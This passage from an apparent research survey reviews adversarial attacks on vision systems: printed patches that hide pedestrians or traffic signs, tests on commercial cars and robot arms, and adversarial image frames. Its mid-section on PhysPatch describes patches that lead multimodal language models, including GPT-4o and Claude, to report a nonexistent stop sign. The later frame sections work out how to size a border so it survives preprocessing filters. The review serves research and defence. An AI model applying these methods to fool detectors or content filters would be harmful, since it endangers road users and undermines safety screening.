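*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that attacks made for one set of transformations often failed under a different set. Training for several kinds of change at once can work well. *NaturalAE* (2020) trained altered stop signs for changes in angle, distance and lighting and for the effects of photography. The printed signs succeeded 82.2% of the time outdoors and 73.3% indoors.

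Adding more transformations does not always help. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), a survey that shares its title with Kurakin and colleagues' paper, reports that complex transformations, such as thin-plate splines, which bend a pattern like cloth, can make training harder and the patch weaker. Yet Wei and colleagues cite an attack with a printed T-shirt in which modelling the cloth this way raised success from 48% to 74% against one detector and from 34% to 61% against another. The extra difficulty seems worthwhile if the real surface bends.

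Woo and Lee trained patches with simulated rain, snow and fog, and concluded that this did not help. These patches reduced the detector's confidence less in every comparison than patches trained without simulated weather, but they reduced its mean average precision more. For the patch on the car roof, mean average precision fell from 56.2% to 4.1% with weather training and to 6.0% without it.

Most attackers ignore the camera's processing. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a patch against a simulated image processor while a second program kept adjusting the processor's settings to weaken the attack. The printed patch hid people from detectors in images from two cameras and four smartphones.

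### Why it helps to leave the background alone

Whole-picture noise worked for Kurakin and colleagues partly because the whole picture was printed on paper, so the attacker controlled every pixel the model received. An attacker can't alter the trees, buildings and sky around a real stop sign, and they shift behind the sign as the car moves. Eykholt and colleagues therefore restricted even their poster to the sign's surface. A pattern there moves with the sign, so one transformation can describe how the whole pattern changes between views.

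Woo and Lee compared the two options for cars seen from above. They put one patch on the roof and, in a separate test, laid three strips on the ground around the car. On digital images, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof patch by 73%. After printing, the roof patches worked better. In direct sunlight on a side street, they cut the detector's confidence in two stationary cars to 25% and 29% of its normal level, while the strips cut it only to 43% and 75%. The strips had almost twice the printed area, about 1.9 square metres compared with 1.0.

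Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb the strips more than the roof patch, because the strips do not move with the car. The strips' narrow shape may also have contributed. Each strip was 25 pixels wide in the digital version, compared with 160 for the shorter side of the roof patch, which left much less room for coarse shapes.

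## How well do printed patches work in realistic scenes and on unfamiliar models?

Printed patches can hide people from object detectors and disrupt robots, but most published success rates come from favourable conditions. The rates usually fall when the camera moves away from the view the patch was designed for, or when the attacker had no access to the model. They can fall further when a complete product combines many video frames. In a test on four commercial cars, 28 of 30 attempts to hide a traffic sign had no effect.

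### Three ways to make an object detector fail

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It starts with far more boxes than it returns. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, scores 25,200 candidates in a 640 × 640 pixel image. The detector drops candidates with confidence below a threshold, typically around 0.5. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping the most confident box and deleting others that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If one 100-pixel square lies 50 pixels to the side of another, they share 5,000 pixels out of 15,000, so the overlap is one third.

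An attacker can aim for three different errors:

- Hiding makes the detector miss a real object. The patch has to push every box that fits the object below the threshold. If 20 candidates fit a pedestrian, suppressing 19 of them is not enough.
- Inventing makes the detector report an object that is not there, which takes only one confident box.
- Mislabelling makes the detector find the object but give it the wrong class. The box has to survive with a new label.

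Most studies measure the damage by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Missed objects, invented objects and badly placed boxes can all lower mAP, so readers can't tell from the score alone which of them the attacker caused.

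### From DPatch to adversarial clothing

Xin Liu and colleagues introduced DPatch, one of the first patches for object detectors, in 2018. They pasted it digitally into a corner of the picture, away from the objects, and the mAP of YOLO and Faster R-CNN fell below 1%. In 2019, Thys and colleagues printed a patch on cardboard. The detector YOLOv2 could fail to detect a person who held it in front of their body.

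Researchers then moved on to clothing, as in the T-shirt attack described earlier. Later teams used image generators to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, or modelled whole garments in three dimensions so the pattern would work from more angles.

Patches that look natural can be less effective. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, compared several of these patches on photographs of pedestrians. The cardboard design lowered the YOLOv3 detector's average precision to 13.89%, while a natural-looking patch from an image generator lowered it to only 34.93%.

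### Making a patch for models the attacker cannot inspect

Against a black-box model, the standard approach is to make the patch on other models, called surrogates, and hope that it transfers. With several surrogates, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of losses,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m L_m(p),$$

where $L_m(p)$ is low when patch $p$ fools surrogate $m$, and $\alpha_m$ is that surrogate's weight. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one model does little for the sum, so training favours patterns that work on all of them.

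Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used this approach in their AdvAD attack. They trained one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and pasted it onto the centre of each object in a standard set of photographs. They did not use a third detector, SSD, in training. The table gives the mAP that remained, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an earlier method that used only YOLOv5.

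| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.75% | 45.61% | 52.07% |
| AdvPatch | 25.24% | 33.57% | 37.47% |
| AdvAD, made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |
| AdvAD, made on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09% | 33.87% | 21.00% |

The patch transfers to SSD, but most of that effect does not require a second surrogate. AdvPatch already lowered SSD's mAP by about 15 points compared with a white square, and AdvAD lowered it by another 5. Including SSD in the training lowered it by 11 more, so access to the target model still matters. The test also covers only one unseen detector, which is a small sample.

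AdvAD adjusts the weights $\alpha_m$ during training, which Zhu and colleagues present as one of their main contributions, but removing this adjustment changed SSD's mAP only from 32.08% to 32.18%. Removing the smoothness penalty had a much larger effect, at least on Faster R-CNN, whose mAP rose from 29.27% to 37.81%.

More surrogates do not guarantee a better patch, because two models may call for opposite changes to the same pixel. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, measured this conflict while designing camouflage for a whole car. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients from two detectors, their similarity is

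$$S = \frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|_2\,\|g_b\|_2}.$$

A value near 1 means the same changes fool both detectors, so the second adds little, while a value near −1 means changes that fool one help the other. The team chose four dissimilar detectors and transformed their gradients so that they no longer opposed each other. In simulated scenes, the resulting camouflage fooled a wider range of unseen detectors than versions made on a single model. Without this correction, an older multi-model method that used dissimilar detectors transferred worse than a method that used only one.

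The car camouflage project gives more weight to surrogate detectors that are hard to fool, while AdvAD's update rule shifts weight towards those the patch already fools.

For their TriPatch attack, Yan and colleagues trained each patch on a single detector but attacked three parts of it at once. One loss term lowers the confidence of boxes labelled "person", another moves boxes away from the real person, and the third targets non-maximum suppression. Removing any of the three terms weakened the attack.

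Their explanation of the third term, that it makes boxes suppress one another, is doubtful. Suppression always keeps the most confident box, so it cannot hide a person by itself. Minimising the term also pushes boxes apart, which makes suppression less likely. The term may help because it includes the boxes' confidence scores and so rewards lowering them.

Yan and colleagues made patches with each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. Average precision always fell below 45%, where 100% means the detector finds everything it found without a patch. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which axis shows the attacked detector, which makes it harder to tell how well the patches transfer. For patches made with YOLO and tested on Faster R-CNN using the pedestrian photographs, the remaining precision is 32% to 44% according to the text, but 1% to 37% according to the table's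 labels. The comparison also lacks a blank patch as a control.

### Driving models that answer in words

Some researchers propose using multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and reply in words, for driving. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models report a stop sign that was not there. They used 992 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision.

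The attack works through image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. Guo and colleagues altered the patch until three versions of the encoder CLIP represented the driving scene similarly to a picture of a stop sign. A language model's encoder may represent pictures in a similar way, so the same patch can affect it. The method also adjusts the patch's position and shape for every frame.

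Across 12 models not used in the training, the success rate averaged 24%. It was 40.3% on GPT-4o, 25.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.3% on Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode. An earlier patch method reached at most 5% on any of them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to their successors. GPT-4o also judged whether the attacks succeeded, although it was one of the models under attack.

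A sticker on a street would have to work across the many frames a moving car records, but each of these patches suits a single frame. Each patch also covers only about 1% of the picture, and its pixels may differ from the original scene by at most 16 levels out of 255, so a printed version would have to reproduce the surface behind it almost exactly. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, noise with the same limit often failed after it was printed.

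### Robots that fail near the patch

The clearest evidence of transfer to unfamiliar models comes from simulated robot arms. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They made a patch using one policy, FastWAM, by maximising the change in its internal signals just before it outputs an action. They did not specify a particular wrong movement, so one patch could work across many tasks.

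The patch is a 25 cm square on the tabletop beneath an object the robot has to handle. Each policy made 400 attempts per condition, and the table gives the share of tasks it completed. The random patch had the same size and position, but its pattern was not optimised.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
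| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π₀ | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

On the four unfamiliar policies, the optimised patch cut average success from 97% to 38%, while the random patch cut it only to 86%. The pattern itself must therefore cause most of the drop. FastWAM is an exception, since the random patch accounts for more than half of its drop.

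The patch's position matters just as much. When the team moved the optimised patch to the lower right of the table, away from the task's objects, LaWAM completed 91% of its tasks, about as many as with a random patch. In six two-object tasks, the team put the patch under the second object. The robots completed only 7 of 300 attempts, but they handled the first object correctly in 90% of the failures. This suggests that an attacker can choose which object the robot will mishandle. However, the two-object test had no random patch for comparison, so part of the effect may come from any unfamiliar square under the object.

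Without a patch, all five policies completed at least 93% of the tasks, so their developers had probably trained them on this benchmark. The policies also received images of the same kinds of scene from similar cameras. A patch could transfer much less well to a robot in a different workplace.

### How large are the physical tests?

The four patch studies above include printed patches, but most of their numbers come from digital images and simulations. They also define success differently, so their success rates cannot be compared directly.

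| Study | What counts as success | Physical test | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Lower mAP | Photographs of printed patches near vehicles and people | Example pictures |
| Yan and colleagues | The detector misses the person | 180 trials with a 24 cm patch | A chart of success rates |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o judges that the answer matches the false stop sign | 10 road scenes | One example |
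| Liu and colleagues | The robot fails its task | Printed patches and a real robot | Both patches disrupted tasks; figures only in a supplement |

Example pictures show that an attack can work but not how often, because someone who photographs a patch many times can choose the frames where it succeeds. Zhu and colleagues describe "high attack success rates" in the physical world but give no rate or number of trials.

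The 180 trials in the pedestrian study are more informative. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (facing the camera or turned 30° to either side). They found the patch most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. With 20 trials, 18 successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. Distance is a larger problem, because they treat 1.5 metres as far range, while a street camera usually watches people from many metres away, where a 24 cm patch would occupy far fewer pixels. Woo and Lee's road test of aerial patches was similarly narrow, with two parked cars.

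### Success across viewpoints

A benchmark with thousands of scenes can test more conditions than a team with a printer. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, collected 14,651 traffic signs from real street photographs and worked out how a patch on each sign would look to the camera. Their program tilts the patch to match the sign and then adjusts its brightness and contrast by

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta .$$

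For a sign in shadow, $\alpha$ might be 0.5 and $\beta$ 0.1. Black then becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.6, so the patch loses half its contrast. A simple digital test would paste it in at full contrast. To check the method, the team photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch. Their perspective correction placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than shifting and resizing alone.

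Existing attacks failed on most images in the benchmark, although patches often succeed nearly 100% of the time in simpler tests. Success on synthetic signs also predicted success on real ones poorly. Lighting and patch position made the most difference, and perspective somewhat less. The benchmark includes many more scenes than any physical study covered here, but its patches are still digital, and each sign appears from only one viewpoint.

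In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) varied the viewpoint continuously. They photographed a scene from many sides, built a three-dimensional model of it, attached a patch to an object in the model, and rendered the result from any position they chose. They call the conditions under which the patch works its operational envelope.

They first checked the renderings against photographs of printed patches on seven objects, including traffic signs, a laptop and a book, taking about 305 photographs of each. They made the patches to get one chosen wrong label from a vision transformer, and tested them on that same model. The table compares the success rate in the photographs with two predictions. "Flat pasting" means warping the patch to fit the view and pasting it onto the picture.

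| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat pasting | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All photographs | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

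Even with full access to the model, the real patches worked in fewer than half of the photographs. Flat pasting greatly overestimated success in close, slanted views, predicting a rate of 60% where the real patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the angle, because pasting keeps a frontal appearance that a real surface loses. But at 1 to 3 metres, the patches worked at least as well from steep angles as from the front. With only seven objects, the differences between rows may largely reflect differences between objects, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of angle in general.

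AdvScene's overall rate is within one percentage point of the real one, partly because errors in different conditions cancel out. Across the eight combinations of distance and angle in the full results, its average error is 6.3 points, compared with 19.0 for flat pasting. It is least reliable beyond 3 metres, where most driving decisions happen.

Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 reconstructed scenes, including 28 from recorded drives. Targeted attacks worked best near the view the team had made the patch for, and success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Larger patches worked better but still failed at some distances and angles. In the driving scenes, success also depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR failed under different conditions, so a patch that fools both in one view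 may fool only one a moment later.

In the same tests, patches trained without random transformations worked almost only near the original view. Training with random changes of angle, position and scale greatly widened the range of views from which patches worked, whereas training only with blur, noise and compression barely helped. A penalty for unprintable colours made little difference, but the tests could not have shown its benefit because the scenes were rendered and nothing was printed.

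### What happens in a commercial car?

An attacker targeting a commercial car doesn't know which model it uses, and the car also has its own software for deciding what to tell the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful attack of this kind, in which altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition on the road.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from detectors, including a version of Robust Physical Perturbations, and generated each one using two surrogate detectors. They put the altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove towards them at 5 mph in bright sunlight. They counted an attack as successful if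 the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, but the same attacks did not hide the speed limit sign from that car. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

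The 84 failures across 28 combinations are strong evidence that these attacks do not work widely. They do not prove that a particular attack never works, because three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car from five brands, while they tested one model from each of four.

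### Memory, tracking and other sensors

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep signs in memory. They showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign's message correctly. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections between frames, drops a lost object much sooner, typically within three seconds.

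Memory makes hiding harder and inventing easier. To hide a sign, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could register it. To invent a sign, it has to work only once. Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to register the sign, and the patch succeeds with probability $f$ at each one. The chances of fooling the whole system are then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^m, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1-(1-f)^m .$$

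With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and inventing succeeds 97% of the time. A test that averages over frames would score both attacks at 50%.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula in which $f$ varies with distance. Their printed copy of Robust Physical Perturbations hid a stop sign from a detector in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. It averaged 56.8% over all distances, but its estimated success against a system with memory was 6.6%. The test was white-box, so the drop was not caused by an unfamiliar model. For another attack, SIB, the estimated success rates on unfamiliar detectors were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. The team tested only hiding on the real cars, so the low success rate there does not show how well fake signs would work.

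These estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car can register a sign. The researchers know only that this takes at most one second. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If a patch works 90% of the time at each chance the car has to register the sign, it hides the sign with a probability of 79% when registration takes a full second, but less than 1% when a single frame of 0.05 seconds is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range. The formula also treats the chances as independent, but neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The formula therefore exaggerates the difference between hiding a sign and inventing one.

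Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars either. The only car the attacks fooled has memory, and the car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the surrogate detectors and the cars' own models probably matter as well.

Other sensors can limit the damage from a hidden object. A patch on a pedestrian's coat may hide the person from a camera detector, but the body still reflects radar and laser pulses. Whether the car then brakes depends on how its software handles the conflicting readings. Radar and lasers help less with a hidden traffic sign, because they can detect the post but not what the sign means. A stored map could supply the sign's meaning if it is up to date. Yuan and Zhang tested only models that use ordinary camera images, and Wang and colleagues recorded the dashboard display, not braking or steering.

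## How do border-only attacks work, and how much border do they need?

Unlike the physical patches in the previous section, an adversarial frame usually goes straight into the image file, so it does not have to survive a printer or a lens. Even a one-pixel-wide frame cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.13% to 10.53%, and a two-pixel frame cut it to 0.44%. These figures are for frames that reach the model unaltered, but many classifiers first resize and crop the picture, which can weaken or remove a thin frame.

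### One trained strip for every picture

Żołna and colleagues published adversarial framing in 2019 as a two-page student abstract at AAAI, a large AI conference, and gave fuller results in a longer version. The frame goes around the picture and covers none of it, so a forbidden video could get past a site's filter with its content intact.

A frame of width $W$ around a picture $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide contains $2W(h+w+2W)$ pixels. Around a 224 × 224 picture, that makes 900 pixels at width 1 and 3,648 at width 4. The attacker trains their colours as follows:

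1. Draw a random number $z$ for each colour value in the frame, and convert it to a colour with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which always gives a result between 0 and 1.
2. Put the same frame around each of 32 training pictures.
3. Run the framed pictures through the network and record the probability it gives to each correct class.
4. Trace the gradients back to the numbers $z$, and adjust them to make the correct classes less likely.
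5. Repeat with the next 32 pictures.

If $\hat x_i$ is picture $i$ with the frame around it, and $f_{y_i}(\hat x_i)$ is the probability of its correct class $y_i$, the training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_{y_i}(\hat x_i).$$

A frame always sits in the same place, so training it doesn't require drawing a random position each time, as patch training does. Żołna and colleagues trained with five passes through ImageNet's training set of more than a million photographs. After training, the attack takes almost no computation, because the attacker only has to add the finished frame to each new picture.

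The logarithm in the training objective slightly handicaps the attack. When the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to that class's score is $1-p$. The slope is therefore 0.01 for a picture that the network still classifies correctly with 99% confidence, but 0.99 for one that it misclassifies with $p$ at 1%. As a result, much of the training effort goes into pictures that the frame already causes the network to misclassify. A different objective might push accuracy at width 1 below 10.53%.

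### Accuracy at each width

The researchers compared the trained frame with a plain black one and one made of random colours. They tested photographs on ResNet-50 and videos on a network that classifies clips of 16 consecutive images. The videos came from UCF101, a collection of clips of people performing 101 kinds of action. Without any frame, ResNet-50 was right 76.13% of the time and the video network 85.95%. The table gives their accuracy with each frame.

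| Frame | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, black | 72.99% | 72.9% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| Photographs, random | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| Photographs, trained | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| Video, black | 84.94% | 84.73% | 84.75% | 84.59% |
| Video, random | 82.57% | 80.53% | 81.11% | 79.74% |
| Video, trained | 65.77% | 22.12% | 9.45% | 2.05% |

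Nearly all the damage comes from the trained pattern, rather than from the network being confused by any unfamiliar border. In control tests on photographs, a black frame lowers accuracy by less than 4 points and a frame of random colours by less than 9, and widening either frame changes little.

The network labelled most of the framed photographs "maypole", even when the researchers trained a new frame from scratch. They suggest that a network can easily mistake a strip of bright colours for a maypole. Giving most photographs the same label would explain why accuracy levels off at 0.1%. ImageNet's test photographs are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, so a network that always answered "maypole" would be right once in a thousand times.

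To check that the attack does not depend on the choice of target class, researchers trained 4-pixel-wide frames for eight randomly chosen targets. The frames made the classifier output the target class for 99.66% of photographs on average, and for 99.15% with the least successful target.

The video network was more robust than it appears from the table. Its pictures measure only 112 × 112 pixels, so a border of a given width takes up about twice the share of the input that it does in a photograph. A 2-pixel border around a video and a 4-pixel border around a photograph both make up 6.8% of the input, yet accuracy was 22.12% on video and 0.1% on photographs. The two tests differ in network, classes and training data, so the reason is unclear. The border is the same in every frame of a video, which avoids flicker that might distract viewers.

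### What heat maps show on framed pictures

Żołna and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for only a few pictures and don't report how often adding a frame moves the highlighted area from the main object to the border.

Alrasheedi and Zhong's attack adds faint noise to the edge of a picture instead of a visible frame. They drew maps for the same picture as the altered border grew wider. On a photograph of a church, a one-pixel border failed and the highlighted area stayed on the building. A five-pixel border succeeded, and most of the highlighted area moved off the building. On another picture, the attack failed at one and five pixels and the map changed little, but at ten pixels the attack succeeded and the map changed sharply.

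These maps add little to the fact that the answer changed, and they are weak evidence that the border changed it by drawing the network's attention. People usually draw them for whichever class the network currently scores highest. If the answer switches from "church" to something else, the new map shows the evidence for a different class, and it would probably look different wherever the attacker had made the change. With the faint noise, some of the newly highlighted areas were outside the border. Alrasheedi and Zhong conjecture that the noise alters the contrast between parts of the picture, and leave this for later work.

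### Fitting a frame to a fixed input size

Adding a frame around a 224 × 224 picture makes the input larger, and ResNet-50 accepts the larger size. For models with a fixed input size, Żołna and colleagues tried three alternatives. The table gives the accuracy that remained on ImageNet after the attack.

| Method | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the frame and use the larger picture | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
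| Shrink the picture, then add the frame | 33.87% | 1.09% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Write the frame over the outer pixels | 43.78% | 3.2% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Add the frame, then shrink everything | 56.12% | 20% | 5.32% | 1.19% |

How the image is shrunk matters a great deal when the frame has width 1, but hardly at all at width 4. Shrinking the image and frame together at the end weakens the attack most because it alters the frame itself, which the researchers say gets mixed with neighbouring pixels.

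With a frame 1 pixel wide, the picture shrinks only slightly, from 226 pixels to 224. A short calculation shows that the frame's pixels mix mainly with each other, along the length of the strip, and hardly at all with the photograph. With ordinary linear interpolation, the outermost pixels of the shrunken picture are still about 99% frame. But each new pixel is slightly wider than an old one, so the two grids move out of alignment along each side. At the corner, a new pixel matches one old pixel. A quarter of the way along, it is an even mix of two neighbours. The grids line up again in the middle and are half a pixel apart again at three quarters. If the trained colours change sharply from one pixel to the next, long stretches of the frame blur.

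An attacker could probably do better than this result suggests, because the researchers never trained the frame through the resizing step. They trained only two frames at each width, one for the larger input and one for the picture they had shrunk first, and reused the larger frame in the last row. An attacker who expects resizing could include it in training, as with EOT, although no training can bring back colours that resizing has averaged away.

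The gap between the top two rows is harder to explain, because at width 1 the frames have almost the same number of pixels (900 and 892) and neither is resized after training. One untested explanation is that a 226-pixel input gives ResNet-50 a final grid of 8 × 8 cells instead of 7 × 7, which changes how the edge lines up with the filters.

### What a centre crop removes

Żołna and colleagues added their frames to photographs already resized to 224 × 224 pixels. But an attacker who uploads a file has to add the frame before the site prepares the picture for its model.

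A common recipe for ImageNet classifiers resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. This cuts 16 pixels from each edge, and

$$\frac{16}{256} = 6.25\% .$$

A frame in the original file that is thinner than 6.25% of the side disappears completely. On a square file 1,024 pixels wide, the recipe removes the outer 64 pixels. If $S$ is the side of the file, frame included, the attacker needs a frame of width

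$$b = \frac{16+W}{256}\,S$$

to leave $W$ pixels in the model's input. For $W = 4$ and $S = 1{,}024$, that means 80 pixels on every side, or 28.8% of the file's area. The cropped part alone takes up 23.4%, so the attacker has to give up nearly a quarter of the file before the frame has any effect at all. A border that thick no longer resembles the thin strip that made the attack attractive.

Wide images lose more from their sides. Under this recipe, a video frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels keeps only its central 945 × 945. The crop removes 67.5 pixels each from the top and bottom but 487.5 each from the left and right, so an adversarial border could realistically survive only as two horizontal strips.

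Some systems shrink the whole picture to the model's input size instead of cropping it. This keeps the border, but a one-pixel strip in a file 1,080 pixels high shrinks to about a fifth of a pixel. The attacker would need a strip about 5 pixels wide in the file for each pixel of border in the input, with a pattern coarse enough to survive the averaging. The published accuracy figures therefore apply to an attacker who controls the last step before the model, or who at least knows how the site prepares its pictures.

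### Finding a frame by queries alone

Sparse-RS, the random-search program that Croce and colleagues used for patches, can also find frames, which replace a photograph's outer pixels. The program makes a new frame for each photograph.

The search starts by setting each red, green and blue value in the frame to 0 or 1 at random. At each step it picks a pixel in the frame as the corner of a square and recolours the part of the square inside the frame. It keeps the new colour only if the scores move towards the attack's goal. The squares shrink to single pixels over the first half of the search, and late in the search only one colour channel changes at a time.

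Letting the squares stick out of the frame allows the attack to recolour more of the frame in one step. A square that has to fit inside a 2-pixel frame can be at most 2 × 2 pixels, but a larger one that overlaps the frame can recolour a long strip. For untargeted attacks on the network VGG, this and a few smaller changes raised the success rate from 77.8% to 90.2%.

The table gives the results of the improved search. The program could make at most 10,000 queries per picture for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones.

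| Attack | Network | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, width 2 | VGG | 90.2% | 2,366 | 763 |
| Any wrong answer, width 2 | ResNet | 94.0% | 1,992 | 588 |
| Chosen answer, width 3 | VGG | 65.7% | 28,182 | 27,590 |
| Chosen answer, width 3 | ResNet | 88.0% | 19,828 | 15,325 |

With access to gradients, an attack on the same frames succeeded every time. The border was therefore large enough, and the shortfall in the table comes from the search. A few hundred queries are often enough to cause some wrong answer, but forcing a specific wrong answer typically takes tens of thousands. A website that returned only "allowed" or "blocked" would not give this program the scores it needs.

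Croce and colleagues also searched for universal frames, 6 pixels wide, for ten target classes. Each step of the search runs the model on 30 pictures, so 100,000 steps take three million runs. Average success was 55.5% on VGG and 65.3% on ResNet, but varied widely by class. Frames for "digital clock" succeeded 96.5% of the time on VGG and 99.8% on ResNet, while frames for "colobus" succeeded 2.5% and 4.1% of the time. With gradients, the average over the same ten classes was above 99% on both networks, so effective colobus frames exist but are hard to find without gradients.

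### Is a frame more efficient than a patch of the same area?

Żołna and colleagues conclude, with reservations, that frames seem to do more damage per pixel than patches. They compare their one-pixel frame, which covers just under 2% of the image, with LaVAN's patch of about the same size. The frame reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.53%, while the patch changed the answer on 78.9% of pictures. They also compare a frame covering under 7% of the image, which had 99.66% targeted success, with Brown and colleagues' patch, which needed about 10% of the image for 90% success.

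They call the comparison burdensome because the attacks differ in shape, placement and design. These differences mostly favour the frame. It always sits in the same place, while Karmon and colleagues needed a patch that worked at any position, and Brown and colleagues needed one that also worked at different scales and angles. The frame was trained on more than a million photographs, and LaVAN's patch on 100. The one-pixel frame could also cause any wrong answer, whereas the patches behind the 78.9% figure were trained to produce one chosen class.

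The two untargeted figures also measure different things. ResNet-50 gets nearly 24% of photographs wrong without any attack, and the 10.53% includes those as failures. Of the photographs it originally got right, the frame spoiled at least

$$1 - \frac{10.53}{76.13} = 86.2\% .$$

The gap is then 86% against 79%, and the frame's easier task could well explain it. In the targeted attacks, the 4-pixel frame covers more than three times as much of the image as LaVAN's patch does, and Żołna and colleagues report no targeted results for thinner frames.

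Croce and colleagues provide a better comparison because they attacked the same two networks with both patches and frames, using closely related search programs. However, the patches and frames still covered unequal areas.

| Attack, by queries alone | Region | Share of picture | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, any wrong answer | 20 × 20 patch | 0.8% | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| One picture, any wrong answer | Frame, width 2 | 3.5% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
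| One picture, chosen answer | 40 × 40 patch | 3.2% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| One picture, chosen answer | Frame, width 3 | 5.3% | 65.7% | 88.0% |
| Any picture, chosen answer | 50 × 50 patch | 5.0% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Any picture, chosen answer | Frame, width 6 | 10.4% | 55.5% | 65.3% |

On VGG, patches are more efficient at forcing a chosen answer, since the frames did worse despite having 1.7 and 2.1 times the area. On ResNet the frames did better every time, but they were always larger, so we can't tell from the table which is more efficient there. The patches in the first four rows had an extra advantage because the program could choose the best position for each picture, while the universal patches had to work wherever they landed.

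The design of the networks may explain the split. ResNet gives every cell of its final grid equal weight, whereas VGG has separate weights for each position and can learn to give the edges less weight. If this is right, the amount of border needed depends on the network as much as on the attack.

Alrasheedi and Zhong's test, in which a 5-pixel frame mostly beat a 50 × 50 patch, does not settle the question either. The frame and patch had unequal areas, and neither attack could reach full strength. The visible attacks changed each colour value by only 3 levels per step for at most 50 steps, so no value could move more than 150 of the 255 levels. A fair test would match the areas, use the same network, training pictures and goal for both attacks, and keep the patch in one position.

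How much border an attack needs also depends on how visible the border is allowed to be. Alrasheedi and Zhong's faint noise needed a border 20 pixels wide, about a third of the picture, to reach an average success rate of 95.2%.

### Border attacks on newer models

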